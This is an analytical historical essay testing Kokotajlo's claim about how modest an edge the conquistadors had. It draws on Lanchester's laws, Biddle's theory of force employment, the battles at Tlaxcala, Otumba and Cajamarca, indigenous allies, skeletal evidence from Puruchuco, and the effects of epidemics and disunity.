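Fain also compared force ratios with outcomes and found that they predicted the winner poorly in both sets of battles. She cautions that the two sets may have defined success differently. Her finding also may not apply to the conquests, because most of her engagements had ratios between 1.5 and 4. Numbers might matter little in that range and still be decisive at 200 to one.

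### How forces are used

Fain concluded that tactics were important in determining combat results and that analysts had paid too little attention to them. Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, made a much larger case for this in his 2004 book *Military Power*. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted existing theories of victory into three groups, based on whether they credit superior numbers, technology, or *force employment*, meaning the doctrine and tactics an army uses to fight with what it has. Biddle argues that force employment is central to modern war.

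Biddle starts from the lethality of weapons since about 1900. Troops who move in the open are killed before their numbers can matter, so an army has to reduce its exposure to fire before it can benefit from being large. Biddle calls the tactics that achieve this the *modern system*. Each improvement in enemy weapons does more harm to an army that hasn't mastered these tactics, and much less to one that has. According to Princeton University Press's summary of the book, this is why the same new technology can have opposite effects.

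Biddle tested the theory on three operations: the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, the failed British attempt to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood in 1944, and the 1991 Gulf War. He also used statistical data and computer simulations. The review in the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* says that he chose cases that seemed to favour the rival theories and that his own theory did better in every case.

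Other readers describe a more modest result. *Biddle* (2006), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, points out that Biddle allows numbers and technology to overwhelm better tactics in some cases. In 1991, the American-led coalition would probably have won because of its technology, however the two sides had used their forces. *Military Power* (2005), a Cambridge University Press review of his book, reads him as giving force employment as big a role as numbers and technology, which is weaker than saying it matters more than either.

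Biddle's theory is a reason to doubt that a side carries a fixed edge from one fight to the next, though it is about conventional war with modern firepower and so is not direct evidence about men with swords and crossbows. In Lanchester's terms, a commander's choices can change the edge, the number of opponents in each fight and even which law applies. In Lanchester's example, the machine-gunners lose once the riflemen get close, although neither side's guns have changed. Kokotajlo's guess that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment would not have conquered Mexico relies on the same idea. If the guess is right, an estimate of the Spaniards' edge based only on their weapons could be badly wrong.

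## How large the conquistadors' edge was

Kokotajlo's second premise is that the Spaniards' edge was modest. The fighting at Tlaxcala in late summer 1519 is a good test of it, because Cortés had steel, horses, guns and crossbows but almost no allies, and he faced trained soldiers on their own ground.

Cortés marched inland with 300 Spaniards, 17 horses, 50 Totonac warriors and 200 porters, according to a 2007 *Military History* article on HistoryNet. On the first day, the Tlaxcalans pretended to retreat and drew him into an ambush by about 3,000 men. The Spaniards held out until dusk and claimed to have killed 17 of them, while one Spaniard was fatally wounded. On the second day, the Spaniards chased a fleeing enemy into another ambush, which left one man dead and 15 wounded. A mass attack on the third day killed one more and wounded 60. Ross Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, reports that 10,000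 warriors then attacked the camp at night. Horsemen broke up that attack, but by then more than 45 Spaniards were dead (50 in HistoryNet's version) and nearly all the others were wounded.

Hassig, a specialist in Aztec warfare, thinks Cortés was certain to lose if the fighting went on. A HistoryNet article makes the same claim, but it probably draws on his work, since it recommends only his books for further reading. Cortés survived because Tlaxcala's rulers decided he was more useful as an ally.

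The casualty figures don't quite add up. The three daytime battles account for only three deaths, so more than 40 men must have died in the night attack or from wounds and illness, unless someone miscounted. The figures for Tlaxcalan losses are even less reliable because they come from the Spaniards, who claimed to have killed 20 or 25 opponents for every man they lost.

We can infer little about the edge from the first day's figures, even if they are right. Seventeen enemy deaths for one Spanish death would imply an edge of 17 under Lanchester's linear law, well above the ten-to-one force ratio. But one more Spanish death would have halved that estimate to 8.5, and the law would then predict a Spanish defeat. Even the 25-to-one edge in the boast would be too small for a Spanish win, because it would make 300 Spaniards equal to 7,500 Tlaxcalans, and more than that took part in the night attack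 alone.

### Steel and cotton

The gap in equipment was smaller than Macmillan's *Visualizing History*, a textbook feature, suggests. *Visualizing History* describes Mexican weapons of wood and stone bouncing off Spanish armour, while Spanish swords slashed through shields of hide and feathers. Armour did keep Spanish deaths low in the first battle at Tlaxcala, but few of the men could afford full plate, and the Tlaxcalans wounded them in the face, the neck and the gaps at the arms. At close range, even plate could not reliably stop a dart from an *atlatl*, or spear-thrower. Stone arrowheads shattered on breastplates and sprayed fragments into the wearers' eyes.

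The Tlaxcalans' wooden swords were edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass that is sharper than steel but much more brittle. Twice in one battle, a Tlaxcalan reportedly cut off a horse's head with a single stroke. Steel swords kept their edge, and a soldier could thrust with them as well as slash.

In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo said that plenty of conquistadors died in battle and that they came close to annihilation several times. He also said that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for the local cloth kind, which was more comfortable and "almost as good". He was answering Daniel Filan, who had read that Aztec weapons could not get through Spanish armour and asked whether this was, in a sense, a godlike power.

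According to HistoryNet, many Spaniards switched to jackets of quilted cotton two or three inches thick. This is good evidence that the gap in armour was small, but not that the gap in weapons was small. Cotton absorbed blows from obsidian well but did not stop crossbow bolts and bullets, especially at close range, so the same jacket gave a Spaniard more protection than it gave a Tlaxcalan.

### Horses

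Douglas Daniel's *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* calls cavalry the "arm of decision", and Mark Cartwright's *Weapons of the Conquistadors* describes it as the most devastating Spanish weapon. At Cintla, near the Gulf coast, 13 horsemen routed a large Maya army that was already fighting the Spanish infantry.

The battle of Otumba in July 1520 is more impressive, because the Spaniards had just escaped from Tenochtitlan and were exhausted. An Aztec army surrounded them and their surviving allies in open country. Horsemen in groups of five repeatedly charged through its ranks and singled out the commanders until the army fled. Daniel relies mainly on Spanish accounts, but he also quotes Aztec testimony collected by the friar Bernardino de Sahagún, which describes the same encirclement and very heavy Aztec losses.

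Cintla probably overstates how effective cavalry was, since most of the Maya there were conscripted commoners. Horses also needed suitable ground. Another HistoryNet article describes how the Tlaxcalans lured Cortés among ravines where his cavalry was of little use. The Spaniards lost 77 horses while fleeing Tenochtitlan along its narrow causeways, according to Brian Geeslin, writing for the Warfare History Network. Cortés could not easily replace lost horses. Of the 17 he took to Tlaxcala, about ten survived the fighting there, all of them wounded. At Xochimilco, Aztecs with improvised pikes stopped a charge and dragged Cortés from his saddle.

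### Crossbows and guns

On the third day at Tlaxcala, missile weapons may have saved the Spaniards. Cortés told half his men to reload while the best shots fired, and this kept the attackers too far away to use their own weapons effectively.

The Spanish could fire very few shots. Cortés had 32 crossbows, 15 arquebuses (an early kind of musket) and four light cannon. HistoryNet gives loading times of about a minute for a crossbow, a minute and a half for an arquebus and half a minute for a cannon. Together they could fire about 50 shots a minute, as many as nine Tlaxcalan archers could. But the Spanish shots hit much harder, and Hassig emphasises that they broke up formations, which Mesoamerican armies found very difficult to do to each other.

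Ammunition was a tighter limit. HistoryNet estimates that the porters could carry enough for seven to 12 hours of hard fighting, and no more was coming. The weapons were also slow and needed accuracy to compensate, which is why the Tlaxcalans tried attacking in the dark.

The battle of Otumba comes closest to a controlled test of firearms. By Geeslin's account, the Spaniards had lost all their guns, cannon and powder, and all but 12 of their crossbows, on the way out of Tenochtitlan. They still beat a larger army in the open, so guns were not necessary for such a victory. *Chapter 1 Additional Material*, a textbook supplement, calls the contribution of guns and crossbows debatable and rates steel swords and armour at least as highly.

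Bernal Díaz, who fought under Cortés throughout the war, seems to have taken these weapons more seriously. He never directly compares them with native bows and slings, but Bow vs. Musket's *The Spanish Conquest of Mexico, part 1* (2021) notes that he always mentions when a party of Spaniards has them.

### Ships on the lake

In the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards also used 13 small warships, or brigantines, which they had to build locally. The ships fought the Aztecs' canoes for control of the lake and supported the advance along the causeways. Hassig considers building them essential to capturing the city.

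The ships were useful only on the lake, and the Spaniards could not have built them alone. Martín López, a Spaniard, directed the work, but Tlaxcalans cut and shaped the timber. The Spaniards contributed mostly López's knowledge and the cannon, so crediting the whole fleet to the edge of a few hundred invaders would be misleading.

### Drill and experience

Daniel thinks tactics mattered as much as weapons. The Spaniards had learned in the Italian wars to fight in close order, with pikemen, swordsmen and gunners protecting one another. Aztec soldiers probably stood about six feet apart, because each man needed room to swing his sword. At Otumba, the Spanish infantry could therefore hold together in the middle of a much larger army while the horsemen broke up the formations around it. On the causeways, the Spaniards had no room to form up, and they fled.

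The parts of the Spanish force also made each other more effective. Closing ranks would have helped the Aztecs against cavalry but would have made them a better target for gunners. Ranking the weapons one by one misses this, because horses were more useful to an army that also had guns.

The contribution of experience from earlier conquests is harder to see. HistoryNet argues that Cortés's first victories in Mexico misled him, because beating conscripts at Cintla did not prepare him for the professional soldiers of Tlaxcala. The Aztecs also had experience of conquest, having expanded since 1428 through battle, intimidation and the slow encirclement of stronger rivals. They lacked experience of Europeans, which is a much narrower disadvantage than a general lack of cunning.

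Pizarro is a better example of learning from experience, since he talked to Cortés and then copied his most successful trick, capturing the ruler.

### Cajamarca and Tlaxcala compared

Cajamarca was the most one-sided encounter of either conquest, and it differed from Tlaxcala in almost every respect. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* describes Cajamarca as an ambush and a massacre.

| | Tlaxcala, 1519 | Cajamarca, 1532 |
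|---|---|---|
| Spaniards | 300 | 168 (or 164) |
| Horsemen | 17 at most | 62 |
| Opponents | 3,000 on the first day, 10,000 in the night attack | 5,000 to 6,000 in the square |
| Their weapons | Swords, spears, bows, slings and darts | Small darts and slings, which they did not use |
| Length of the fighting | Several days | About half an hour |
| Opponents killed | 17 claimed on the first day, no reliable total | About 2,000 |
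| Spaniards dead | 45 to 50 | None |

Cajamarca gives no usable figure for the edge, because 2,000 Incas died and no Spaniards did, which makes the ratio infinite. The walls of the square, which might have hampered cavalry in an ordinary battle, kept the victims from escaping.

Cavalry also made up a much larger share of Pizarro's force than of Cortés's. World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* counts 62 horsemen among the 260 men Pizarro had on the coast in 1532, and he seems to have taken nearly all the horsemen inland. More than a third of his men at Cajamarca were on horseback, compared with about one in 18 of Cortés's at Tlaxcala.

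Surprise would have achieved much less if Atahualpa had been more careful. "The Inca were overconfident," says Adam Herring, a pre-Columbian expert at Southern Methodist University. If he is right, the Spanish won partly because of an Inca mistake, and an invader cannot count on such mistakes.

Tlaxcala is much better evidence, but still imperfect. Hassig finds signs that one part of the Tlaxcalan army, which answered to a rival of the commanding general, was not fighting as hard as it could. The Spaniards may therefore have survived with a smaller edge than they would have needed against a united army.

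### "Thousands of years behind"

Kokotajlo wrote in his essay that the conquistadors' technological advantage "was not overwhelming". A reader replied by quoting the military historian Bret Devereaux, who had put Native American armies "thousands of years behind their Old World agrarian counterparts". The phrase comes from *Collections* (2021), a post about the strategy game Europa Universalis IV on his blog, ACOUP.

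Devereaux considers the European conquest of the Americas "wildly overdetermined". In his view, any one of horses, steel, ocean-going ships, disciplined formations or disease would probably have given almost any complex farming society of the Old World an overwhelming military advantage. Apart from the ships, the decisive technologies were old. A Roman or Han Chinese army from some 1,500 years earlier would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean.

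Devereaux cites the historians John Guilmartin and W. E. Lee in support. Guilmartin's 1991 chapter "The Cutting Edge" analyses the Spanish overthrow of the Inca Empire, and Lee wrote about warfare in North America. Devereaux says both make clear how large the gap was, and that pikes, horses and metal axes often changed more than guns did.

The gap of thousands of years is a serious objection to calling the technology similar. But it measures how long ago people in Eurasia invented something, while the edge needed for conquest depends on how many opponents the invention lets one soldier defeat. Obsidian swords, for example, could behead a horse even though they were ancient technology by Eurasian dates.

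Devereaux is also writing about armies. He may well be right that the first Old World society able to put an army in the Americas was very likely to conquer them, but it doesn't follow that 300 men could do so. Cortés was losing at Tlaxcala even though he had steel, horses, guns and disciplined infantry.

Kokotajlo later clarified that he meant the conquistadors' advantage looked small on paper, and that it was obviously large judged by its results. This removes much of the disagreement but creates a problem for his premise, because how large an advantage looks on paper depends on who is assessing it. A military historian who sees that one side has horses and pikes might predict a rout, while someone looking for machine guns might predict an even fight.

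### Five hundred warriors with Spanish equipment

Kokotajlo argues that equipment was not enough. His main reason is that he doubts 500 local warriors, equipped and expertly trained by Cortés, would have conquered Mexico. This thought experiment keeps the equipment the same and changes the people, so any difference in the outcome must come from something other than equipment.

Changing the people changes several things at once. The warriors would not have the Spaniards' experience of war in Europe, or their claim to represent a powerful king overseas. They would know the languages and the country, but they would also have local enemies from the start, which could matter a great deal. Texcoco joined a coalition led by strangers, and it might have refused to join one led by a neighbour with new weapons. If the 500 failed, we would not know which of these differences was responsible.

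It is also unclear what expert training includes. Pikes are most useful to men who can fight in close order, and a complete training might also have to cover shipbuilding. The more the warriors learn, the more they gain the Spaniards' skill as well as their equipment, and with enough training, little except diplomacy and judgement could explain a failure. If they learn only to handle the weapons, they might fail because of poor tactics, and that failure would not be evidence about cunning.

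The answer probably depends most on which 500 warriors Cortés chooses. Tlaxcala already had a large, disciplined army, and a HistoryNet article argues that it mainly needed a way to break through Aztec lines. Five hundred Tlaxcalans with horses and guns might have provided that, since the 250 Spaniards who survived the fighting in Tlaxcala went on to do so. But Tlaxcala's four kings would then have ruled the conquered territory, with the 500 as their best troops. Five hundred Totonacs, whom the same article describes as "not especially warlike", would have had far worse prospects.

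Kokotajlo's doubt may therefore be justified for some groups of warriors and not for others. Intuition can't settle this, because people have to guess how rival cities would have reacted, and they already know that Cortés won. Real comparisons are more useful, even when they are messy. Otumba, for example, shows what largely the same Spaniards could do against the same enemy without their guns. Testing the whole thought experiment this way would require cases in which local rulers acquired European horses and weapons, and cases in which Spaniards with the usual equipment lost.

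### Two meanings of "modest"

In a single clash, the Spaniards' edge was large. They survived for days against good soldiers who outnumbered them at least ten to one. The lower of the kill ratios they claimed was 20, which is quite possibly an exaggeration. Under either of Lanchester's laws, an edge of 20 would have been more than enough to overcome the odds in most of the Second World War engagements that Fain studied.

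The same edge was small against a whole society. Under the linear law, it would make Cortés's original 500 men equal to 10,000 warriors, but at least 80,000 defended Tenochtitlan by Kokotajlo's figures. Pizarro's 168 men would have been equal to 3,360 armed opponents, in an empire of eight to ten million people according to Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025).

Lakeman also estimates that only 100,000 of those people were ethnic Incas. They ruled 80 to 100 people each without steel or horses. A small group can therefore control a large population without that technological edge once it has a state to work through, so the number of people the Spaniards came to rule is a poor measure of how well they fought.

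Kokotajlo's premise that the conquistadors had a modest edge holds if "modest" means far too small to defeat an empire in open battle, but not if it means slight. Three hundred men who were each twice as effective as a Tlaxcalan soldier would probably have died in the first ambush.

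## Indigenous allies and the corrected numbers

The 1,000 or so Spaniards at the siege of Tenochtitlan were too few to take the city alone, even with a large capability edge. Indigenous allies provided the additional fighters they needed, and also fed the army, carried its supplies and paddled its canoes.

### Who besieged Tenochtitlan

In his Oxford University Press essay on the myths of the siege, the historian Matthew Restall puts the Spaniards at less than 1% of the attackers. The others included Africans, Taínos whom the Spaniards had enslaved in the Caribbean, and Totonacs from the coast. Most were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Aztecs. More than half of all the attackers came from towns the Aztecs had ruled, so Tlaxcala, the best-known ally, cannot have supplied most of the army.

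If there were 1,000 Spaniards, "less than 1%" means that the army included more than 99,000 others. Kokotajlo gives 80,000 to 200,000 allies for the final assault, but his later remark that Cortés's army was 98% native would mean only 49,000 for the same number of Spaniards. Raising the native share from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the number of allies. Other published figures run from 50,000 to 240,000, and Cortés claimed about 150,000 partway through the siege.

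Even the number of Spaniards is a little uncertain. Restall says the 68 men the defenders captured in late June were roughly a tenth of the company at the time, which implies about 680 Spaniards. With that number, Kokotajlo's lowest figure for the allies also fits Restall's percentage.

The Spanish count is still much better than the allied one, partly because money depended on it. Cortés held a muster on 28 April 1521, just before the siege. According to Noticonquista (2021), a history project at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, one purpose was to provide an inventory for later rewards and claims. The Tlaxcalans held their own muster the next day, but Cortés had less reason to record them man by man.

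It is also unclear who should count as an ally. The anthropologist Eric Wolf, quoted in *The Abandonment of the Amerindian allies and the new plan*, lists what the allies did besides supplying most of the infantry. They manned the canoes that covered the Spanish ships, carried and cooked the food, kept communications open between the coast and the highlands, and policed the territory behind the army. A count of warriors leaves out many of these people, even though the siege would have failed without them.

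The army also changed size from week to week. After the Spanish defeat in late June, men from Texcoco, Chalco, Cholula and dozens of other towns went home. The remaining attackers went on destroying the city house by house, while the defenders were short of food and sick with smallpox. The allies came back in July as the defenders retreated to Tlatelolco, the northern part of the island. The attackers entered the great market there on 1 August.

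The Spaniards lost just over 80 men, dead or captured, in the defeat that set off these departures. Losing 80 ordinary soldiers would hardly weaken an army of 100,000. Yet tens of thousands of allies left afterwards, which suggests that they thought the Spaniards mattered far more than their numbers implied, or at least that they took the defeat as a sign of who would win. Some may have wanted to get back to their fields, and the allies may have lost many more men in that battle than the Spaniards did. Still, the episode is some evidence that the Spaniards, who made up 1% of the army, were holding the alliance together.

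### Why Tlaxcala joined

Tlaxcala had stayed independent of the Aztec Empire for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press) that Tlaxcala's rulers and other indigenous groups saw a chance to overturn the political order in their own favour. Tlaxcala contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a safe place to retreat to, and knowledge of the terrain and how local armies fought.

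Tlaxcala's rulers had a different idea of alliance from the Spaniards'. Like the Aztecs, strong city-states in central Mexico usually taxed their subjects without trying to run their politics, religion or economy. Carballo's example is Tlaxcala's arrangement with the Otomi, a people on its northern frontier who were the first to fight Cortés when he arrived. Spain, by contrast, was beginning to build an empire that controlled its subjects directly. Carballo thinks this difference explains why the allies expected a different result when they helped the Spaniards.

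The terms usually reported for the renewed alliance of 1520 fit his account. Tlaxcala wanted the city of Cholula, an equal share of the spoils, the right to build a fortress in Tenochtitlan, and permanent freedom from tribute. These are the demands of a state that expected to be one of the region's main powers after the war. Its rulers had spent three weeks finding out how well the Spaniards fought, and they seem to have judged that correctly, but they had no similar way to find out what Spanish rule would be like.

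Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. This is generally true, but Tlaxcala fared better than most allies. Spain recognised it as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century. Carballo told Learn that the Tlaxcalans were relatively insulated from colonial interference for some time, and they kept fighting alongside the Spaniards in wars from Central America to what is now the south-western United States.

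In his 2018 book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall makes a stronger claim about who was in charge. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the same title, he argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital, including a detour to Cholula, which had recently left an alliance with Tlaxcala and joined the Aztecs. In his account, the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre there as a punishment, with no Spanish input. He treats the final siege as a war between factions of Nahua nobles, during which leading families in Texcoco formed a new alliance with Tlaxcala.

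Cañizares-Esguerra accepts nearly all of this, but he objects that Restall still portrays only the Europeans as cruel after showing that local lords led the massacres.

If Restall is right about the route and Cholula, some of the diplomatic skill that Kokotajlo credits to Cortés was Tlaxcala's, which further weakens the case for a Spanish advantage in cunning. But the Tlaxcalans did not get the regional order they wanted, and Spain came to rule the country. Tlaxcala may have used Cortés very effectively for two years and still misjudged what would follow.

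The indigenous sources are no more neutral than the Spanish ones. The *Historia de Tlaxcala*, which the historian Diego Muñoz Camargo compiled and took to King Philip II, shows local people giving Cortés turkeys and other food at their first meeting. An Otomi map from the same century shows horsemen beheading people in those first encounters. Tlaxcala was asking the king to respect its autonomy and wanted to look as though it had always been loyal. Having exaggerated its loyalty, it may also have exaggerated its military help, so we cannot correct Spanish boasting simply by adopting Tlaxcala's version.

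### Pizarro's allies

Kokotajlo's essay has much less on the allies in Peru. It mentions an alliance with some of the Inca generals but gives no numbers.

The best-known allies are three peoples the Incas had conquered only two or three generations earlier: the Huanca of the central highlands, the Cañari of what is now southern Ecuador, and the Chachapoya of what is now northern Peru. Atahualpa's side had massacred many of the Cañari during the civil war. The Huanca supplied Pizarro's army with food, porters and fighters. A generation later, their lords went to the Spanish courts to claim rewards, bringing lists of what they had given, recorded on knotted cords, so they too had a reason to make their contribution look large.

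These alliances mattered most in 1536, when Manco Inca's forces besieged Cuzco and attacked Lima. About 190 Spaniards held Cuzco against an army that some estimates put as high as 200,000, a force ratio of more than 1,000 to 1. That ratio leaves out the Cañari, the Chachapoya and the other Andeans inside the city, including some of Manco's own relatives. Nobody has a reliable count of them, so the true ratio is unknown.

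NOVA, an American television science series, says the Incas at Lima fought a small core of well-armed Spaniards and "a far larger supporting army of Indians". This description comes from publicity for a documentary, so it is not a careful estimate. The journalist Heather Pringle takes a similar but more cautious view in *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?* (2010). She notes that Spanish chroniclers occasionally mention indigenous allies, and suspects that the chroniclers understated the numbers to look braver to readers at home. The Incas had made many enemies during their own conquests, especially on the northern coast, where Pizarro landed.

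### The skeletons at Puruchuco

Human remains from a site near Lima can be used to check the chroniclers' accounts. In *Violence and weapon‐related trauma at Puruchuco‐Huaquerones, Peru* (2010), Murphy, Gaither and colleagues examined the remains of 258 people over 15 from two cemeteries, dated to about 1470 to 1540. They looked for *perimortem* injuries, which happen around the time of death and show no sign of healing. Bower's *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence* describes which injuries the team linked to Spanish weapons.

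| | Cemetery 57AS03 | Huaquerones cemetery |
|---|---|---|
| Skeletons examined | 120 | 138 |
| People with perimortem injuries | 30 (25%) | 18 (13%) |
| People with injuries probably from Spanish weapons | 5 | 0 |

One of the five had two holes in his skull that fit an early, low-velocity gun. Another had three small rectangular holes in the back of the head, like those on skulls from an English battlefield of 1461, where soldiers used weapons with steel spikes or beaks. Clubs and maces, the usual Inca weapons, probably caused most of the skull injuries. In an earlier count by the documentary team, reported in NOVA's *The Producer's Story*, three of 70 people showed clear signs of death from Spanish weapons. That is about 4%, the same share as five of 120.

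We can't conclude that indigenous allies killed the other 25 people in the first cemetery. Families had buried many of the dead there hastily in shallow graves, and Murphy (2007), in *Grave Analysis*, thought that many of the violent deaths in the later burials probably happened during the siege of Lima, but the dating is too broad to prove it. Spaniards could also have used Inca clubs, and a wound that damaged only soft tissue leaves no mark on a skeleton, whichever side inflicted it.

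The 18 injured people in the second cemetery are even weaker evidence about Pizarro's allies. World Archaeology's *Incas under fire* reports that the injuries most likely came from fighting between Inca communities after the Spaniards arrived. That would indicate disorder, but not necessarily that people were fighting for Spain.

The team found no sword injuries, although Spanish documents describe the steel sword as a favourite weapon. Murphy attributes this to many of Pizarro's men being fortune-seekers rather than trained soldiers. They may instead have done much of their killing from horseback with lances. The documentary team thought a rider might have made the three holes in the second skull.

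Allies can do most of the killing in a war even when the core force is much deadlier man for man, so the Spaniards could have had a large edge even if they caused few of the injuries. Suppose they made up one in 100 of the attackers at Lima and caused five of the 30 violent deaths, while their allies caused the other 25. Each Spaniard would then have killed about 20 times as many people as each ally. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real proportion of Spaniards, and five skeletons are far too few for an estimate.

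### The required edge with the allies counted

Counting the allies changes the required edge enormously, but the result depends on who is assumed to have the edge. Let $S$ be the number of Spaniards, $A$ the number of allies and $D$ the number of defenders. Under Lanchester's linear law, if everyone in the coalition shares the same edge $e$, the coalition wins when

$$e > \frac{D}{S + A}$$

If only the Spaniards have an edge and each ally fights exactly as well as a defender, it wins when

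$$e > \frac{D - A}{S}$$

Kokotajlo's essay gives 1,000 Spaniards, 80,000 to 200,000 allies and 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The ends of those ranges give four cases.

| Allies | Defenders | Edge if the whole coalition shares it | Edge if only the Spaniards have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 80,000 | 0.4 | none |
| 80,000 | 80,000 | about 1 | none |
| 200,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 80,000 | 300,000 | 3.7 | 220 |

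In the first row, the coalition would win even if each of its members were less than half as effective as a defender. In the last row, each Spaniard would have to be worth 220 defenders, more than the 200 implied by 500 Spaniards facing 100,000 Aztecs without allies. The allies still help in that case, since 1,000 Spaniards without them would each have to be worth 300 defenders. Whether the corrected numbers imply that the Spaniards needed only a small edge therefore depends on the assumed sizes of both armies.

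The fighting at Tlaxcala makes some of these cases unlikely. The highest kill ratio the Spaniards claimed there was 25 to one. At that rate, 1,000 Spaniards could make up for a shortfall of 25,000 allies. If the allies had no edge of their own, 80,000 of them could then have beaten at most 105,000 defenders, and 200,000 could have beaten at most 225,000. Either there were far fewer than 300,000 defenders, or the Spaniards helped to win in some way that a kill ratio does not measure.

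The Spaniards may well have made their allies more effective. Horsemen and cannon could break up an enemy formation, and thousands of Tlaxcalans could then attack the gap. The middle of both ranges gives 140,000 allies and 190,000 defenders. If the Spaniards contribute only their own fighting, each of them has to be worth 50 defenders for the coalition to break even. If their help makes every ally 35% more effective, the coalition breaks even with Spaniards who fight no better than defenders. A small improvement across a large allied force can therefore matter as much as an enormous edge in the core force, and we cannot tell from the outcome of the siege which of the two the Spaniards provided.

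The June departures are another reason to be careful with these numbers. If there were 100,000 allies and 100,000 defenders, the Spaniards needed no edge of their own. If 40,000 allies then went home, 1,000 Spaniards would need an edge of 40, and 680 would need about 59, even though their weapons and skill had not changed. They probably never had an edge that large, but they survived until the allies came back, presumably because hungry and sick defenders on an island were in no condition to drive them off. The law assumes a fight to the finish, which neither side could manage in those weeks.

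Kokotajlo's essay already discusses the allies in Mexico. It gives their numbers, says that Cortés gained local allies who resented Aztec rule, and attributes the conquests in large part to diplomacy. It also says that some cities joined Cortés and later abandoned him. The correction changes what we can conclude from his numbers. Cortés's 500 men are still good evidence that a very small group can start a conquest. But the city fell to an army roughly the size of its defenders', so we can infer little from its fall about how much more capable than their enemies those men had to be.

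The Spaniards still mattered. Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades without overthrowing them, but the Aztec capital fell less than two years after Tlaxcala joined Cortés. An epidemic struck and Texcoco changed sides in the same period, so the Spaniards' share of the credit is uncertain. Wolf writes that Spanish equipment and tactics "carried the day" while indigenous help "determined the outcome of the war". Both can be true if the coalition needed both contributions to win. In that case, the credit cannot be divided into percentages, even with accurate troop counts.

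The correction is much smaller for the fighting in Tlaxcala in 1519, because the 50 Totonac warriors added only a sixth to Cortés's 300 Spaniards.

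## Disunity, disease and captured rulers among the defenders

In Mexico, the Spaniards won battles against healthy armies at Cintla and Otumba, but they never defeated a large state that was both healthy and united. Tlaxcala was wearing them down in 1519 when its rulers decided to make peace. The people of Tenochtitlan drove them out in June 1520, months before smallpox reached the city. By the time they came back and won, an epidemic had killed the Aztec ruler and much of his empire had changed sides. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war and captured the winner.

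Division, disease and the loss of a ruler all reduce the force defenders can use, but by very different amounts. Suppose that 500 invaders face a society with 100,000 warriors under Lanchester's linear law, that people who change sides fight as well as before, and that disease spares the invaders.

| What happens to the defenders | Edge the 500 need |
|---|---|
| They stay united and healthy | 200 |
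| An epidemic kills 30% of them | 140 |
| 30% stand aside | 140 |
| 30% join the invaders | 80 |
| An epidemic kills 90% of them | 20 |
| Half join the invaders | none |
| A captive ruler orders everyone to wait | none while they obey, then 200 again |

Each defector counts twice, because the defenders lose a fighter and the invaders gain one. An epidemic would have to kill 60% of the defenders to help the invaders as much as 30% defecting would.

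### Subject cities and rival brothers

A new Aztec ruler usually began his reign by raiding subject towns to show that he could enforce obedience. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, argues that the epidemic of 1520 disrupted this practice. Cuitlahuac, who had led the revolt against the Spaniards, died after 80 days as ruler. His young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to force the towns to obey before Cortés returned. Cortés then won them over one by one, often through diplomacy.

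In the summer of 1520, after driving the Spaniards out, the Aztecs under Cuitlahuac called on the other native kingdoms to join them against the invaders. The Spaniards were then at their weakest. But in Tlaxcala, a ruler named Maxixcatzin persuaded his people to stay with Cortés, and they rejected the alliance because the offer came from their oldest enemy.

The Inca ruler Huayna Capac died on campaign in the north in 1527, according to *Telltale DNA*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* puts his death in 1528. His eldest son died soon afterwards. Another son, Huascar, took power in Cuzco, while Atahualpa kept control of the army in the north, and the two went to war. Conquered provinces rebelled at the same time.

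Atahualpa had tens of thousands of experienced soldiers in the field when Pizarro arrived, probably more than a ruler at peace would have had, but the civil war had left the empire's soldiers without a common loyalty. Atahualpa's generals had just beaten Huascar's supporters, who had reason to welcome anyone who removed Atahualpa, and Pizarro allied himself with such factions. Six years earlier, he would have faced Huayna Capac at the head of an undivided army.

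### When the epidemics struck

Smallpox reached Mexico with the fleet that Velázquez sent to arrest Cortés. It landed in April or May 1520, when Cortés already had Tlaxcala as an ally and was living in Tenochtitlan. The disease reached Tlaxcala, 150 miles inland, around September and the capital in September or October. It therefore played no part in the Spaniards' first successes, and it had not yet weakened the people of the capital when they drove the Spaniards out.

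*Emergence of epidemic diseases*, a medical review, calls smallpox "the pivotal factor" in the Aztec defeat and places the outbreak during the siege. But the siege began in May 1521, at least seven months after the disease arrived. Some people in the city were still sick then, though according to an indigenous chronicle that McCaa quotes, the Spaniards came back once the plague had "lessened somewhat".

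Historians disagree about how many people died. Francis Brooks argued that the outbreak was mild, like smallpox in Europe at the time. McCaa checked Brooks's sources, along with many others in Spanish and Nahuatl, and concluded that Brooks had misread some of his own. McCaa thinks the death rate was several times higher than in Europe but lower than the one-half reported in some accounts. He declines to choose between a fifth, a quarter and a third.

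That fits *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, which reports five to eight million deaths within six months in a population of 25 million, or 20% to 32%. The population figure is disputed and far larger than Kokotajlo's "several million" for the Aztec Empire, so the percentages are more useful than the counts. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) attributes another seven to 17 million deaths to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576, so much of Mexico's population collapse came decades after Tenochtitlan fell.

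The dates for Peru are much less certain. According to *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013), the standard account is now that smallpox travelled overland ahead of the Spaniards, killed Huayna Capac and so caused the civil war. But early writers disagree about his symptoms. Some mention fevers, others smallpox or measles, and a fever with a severe rash would also fit bartonellosis, a South American disease carried by sandflies.

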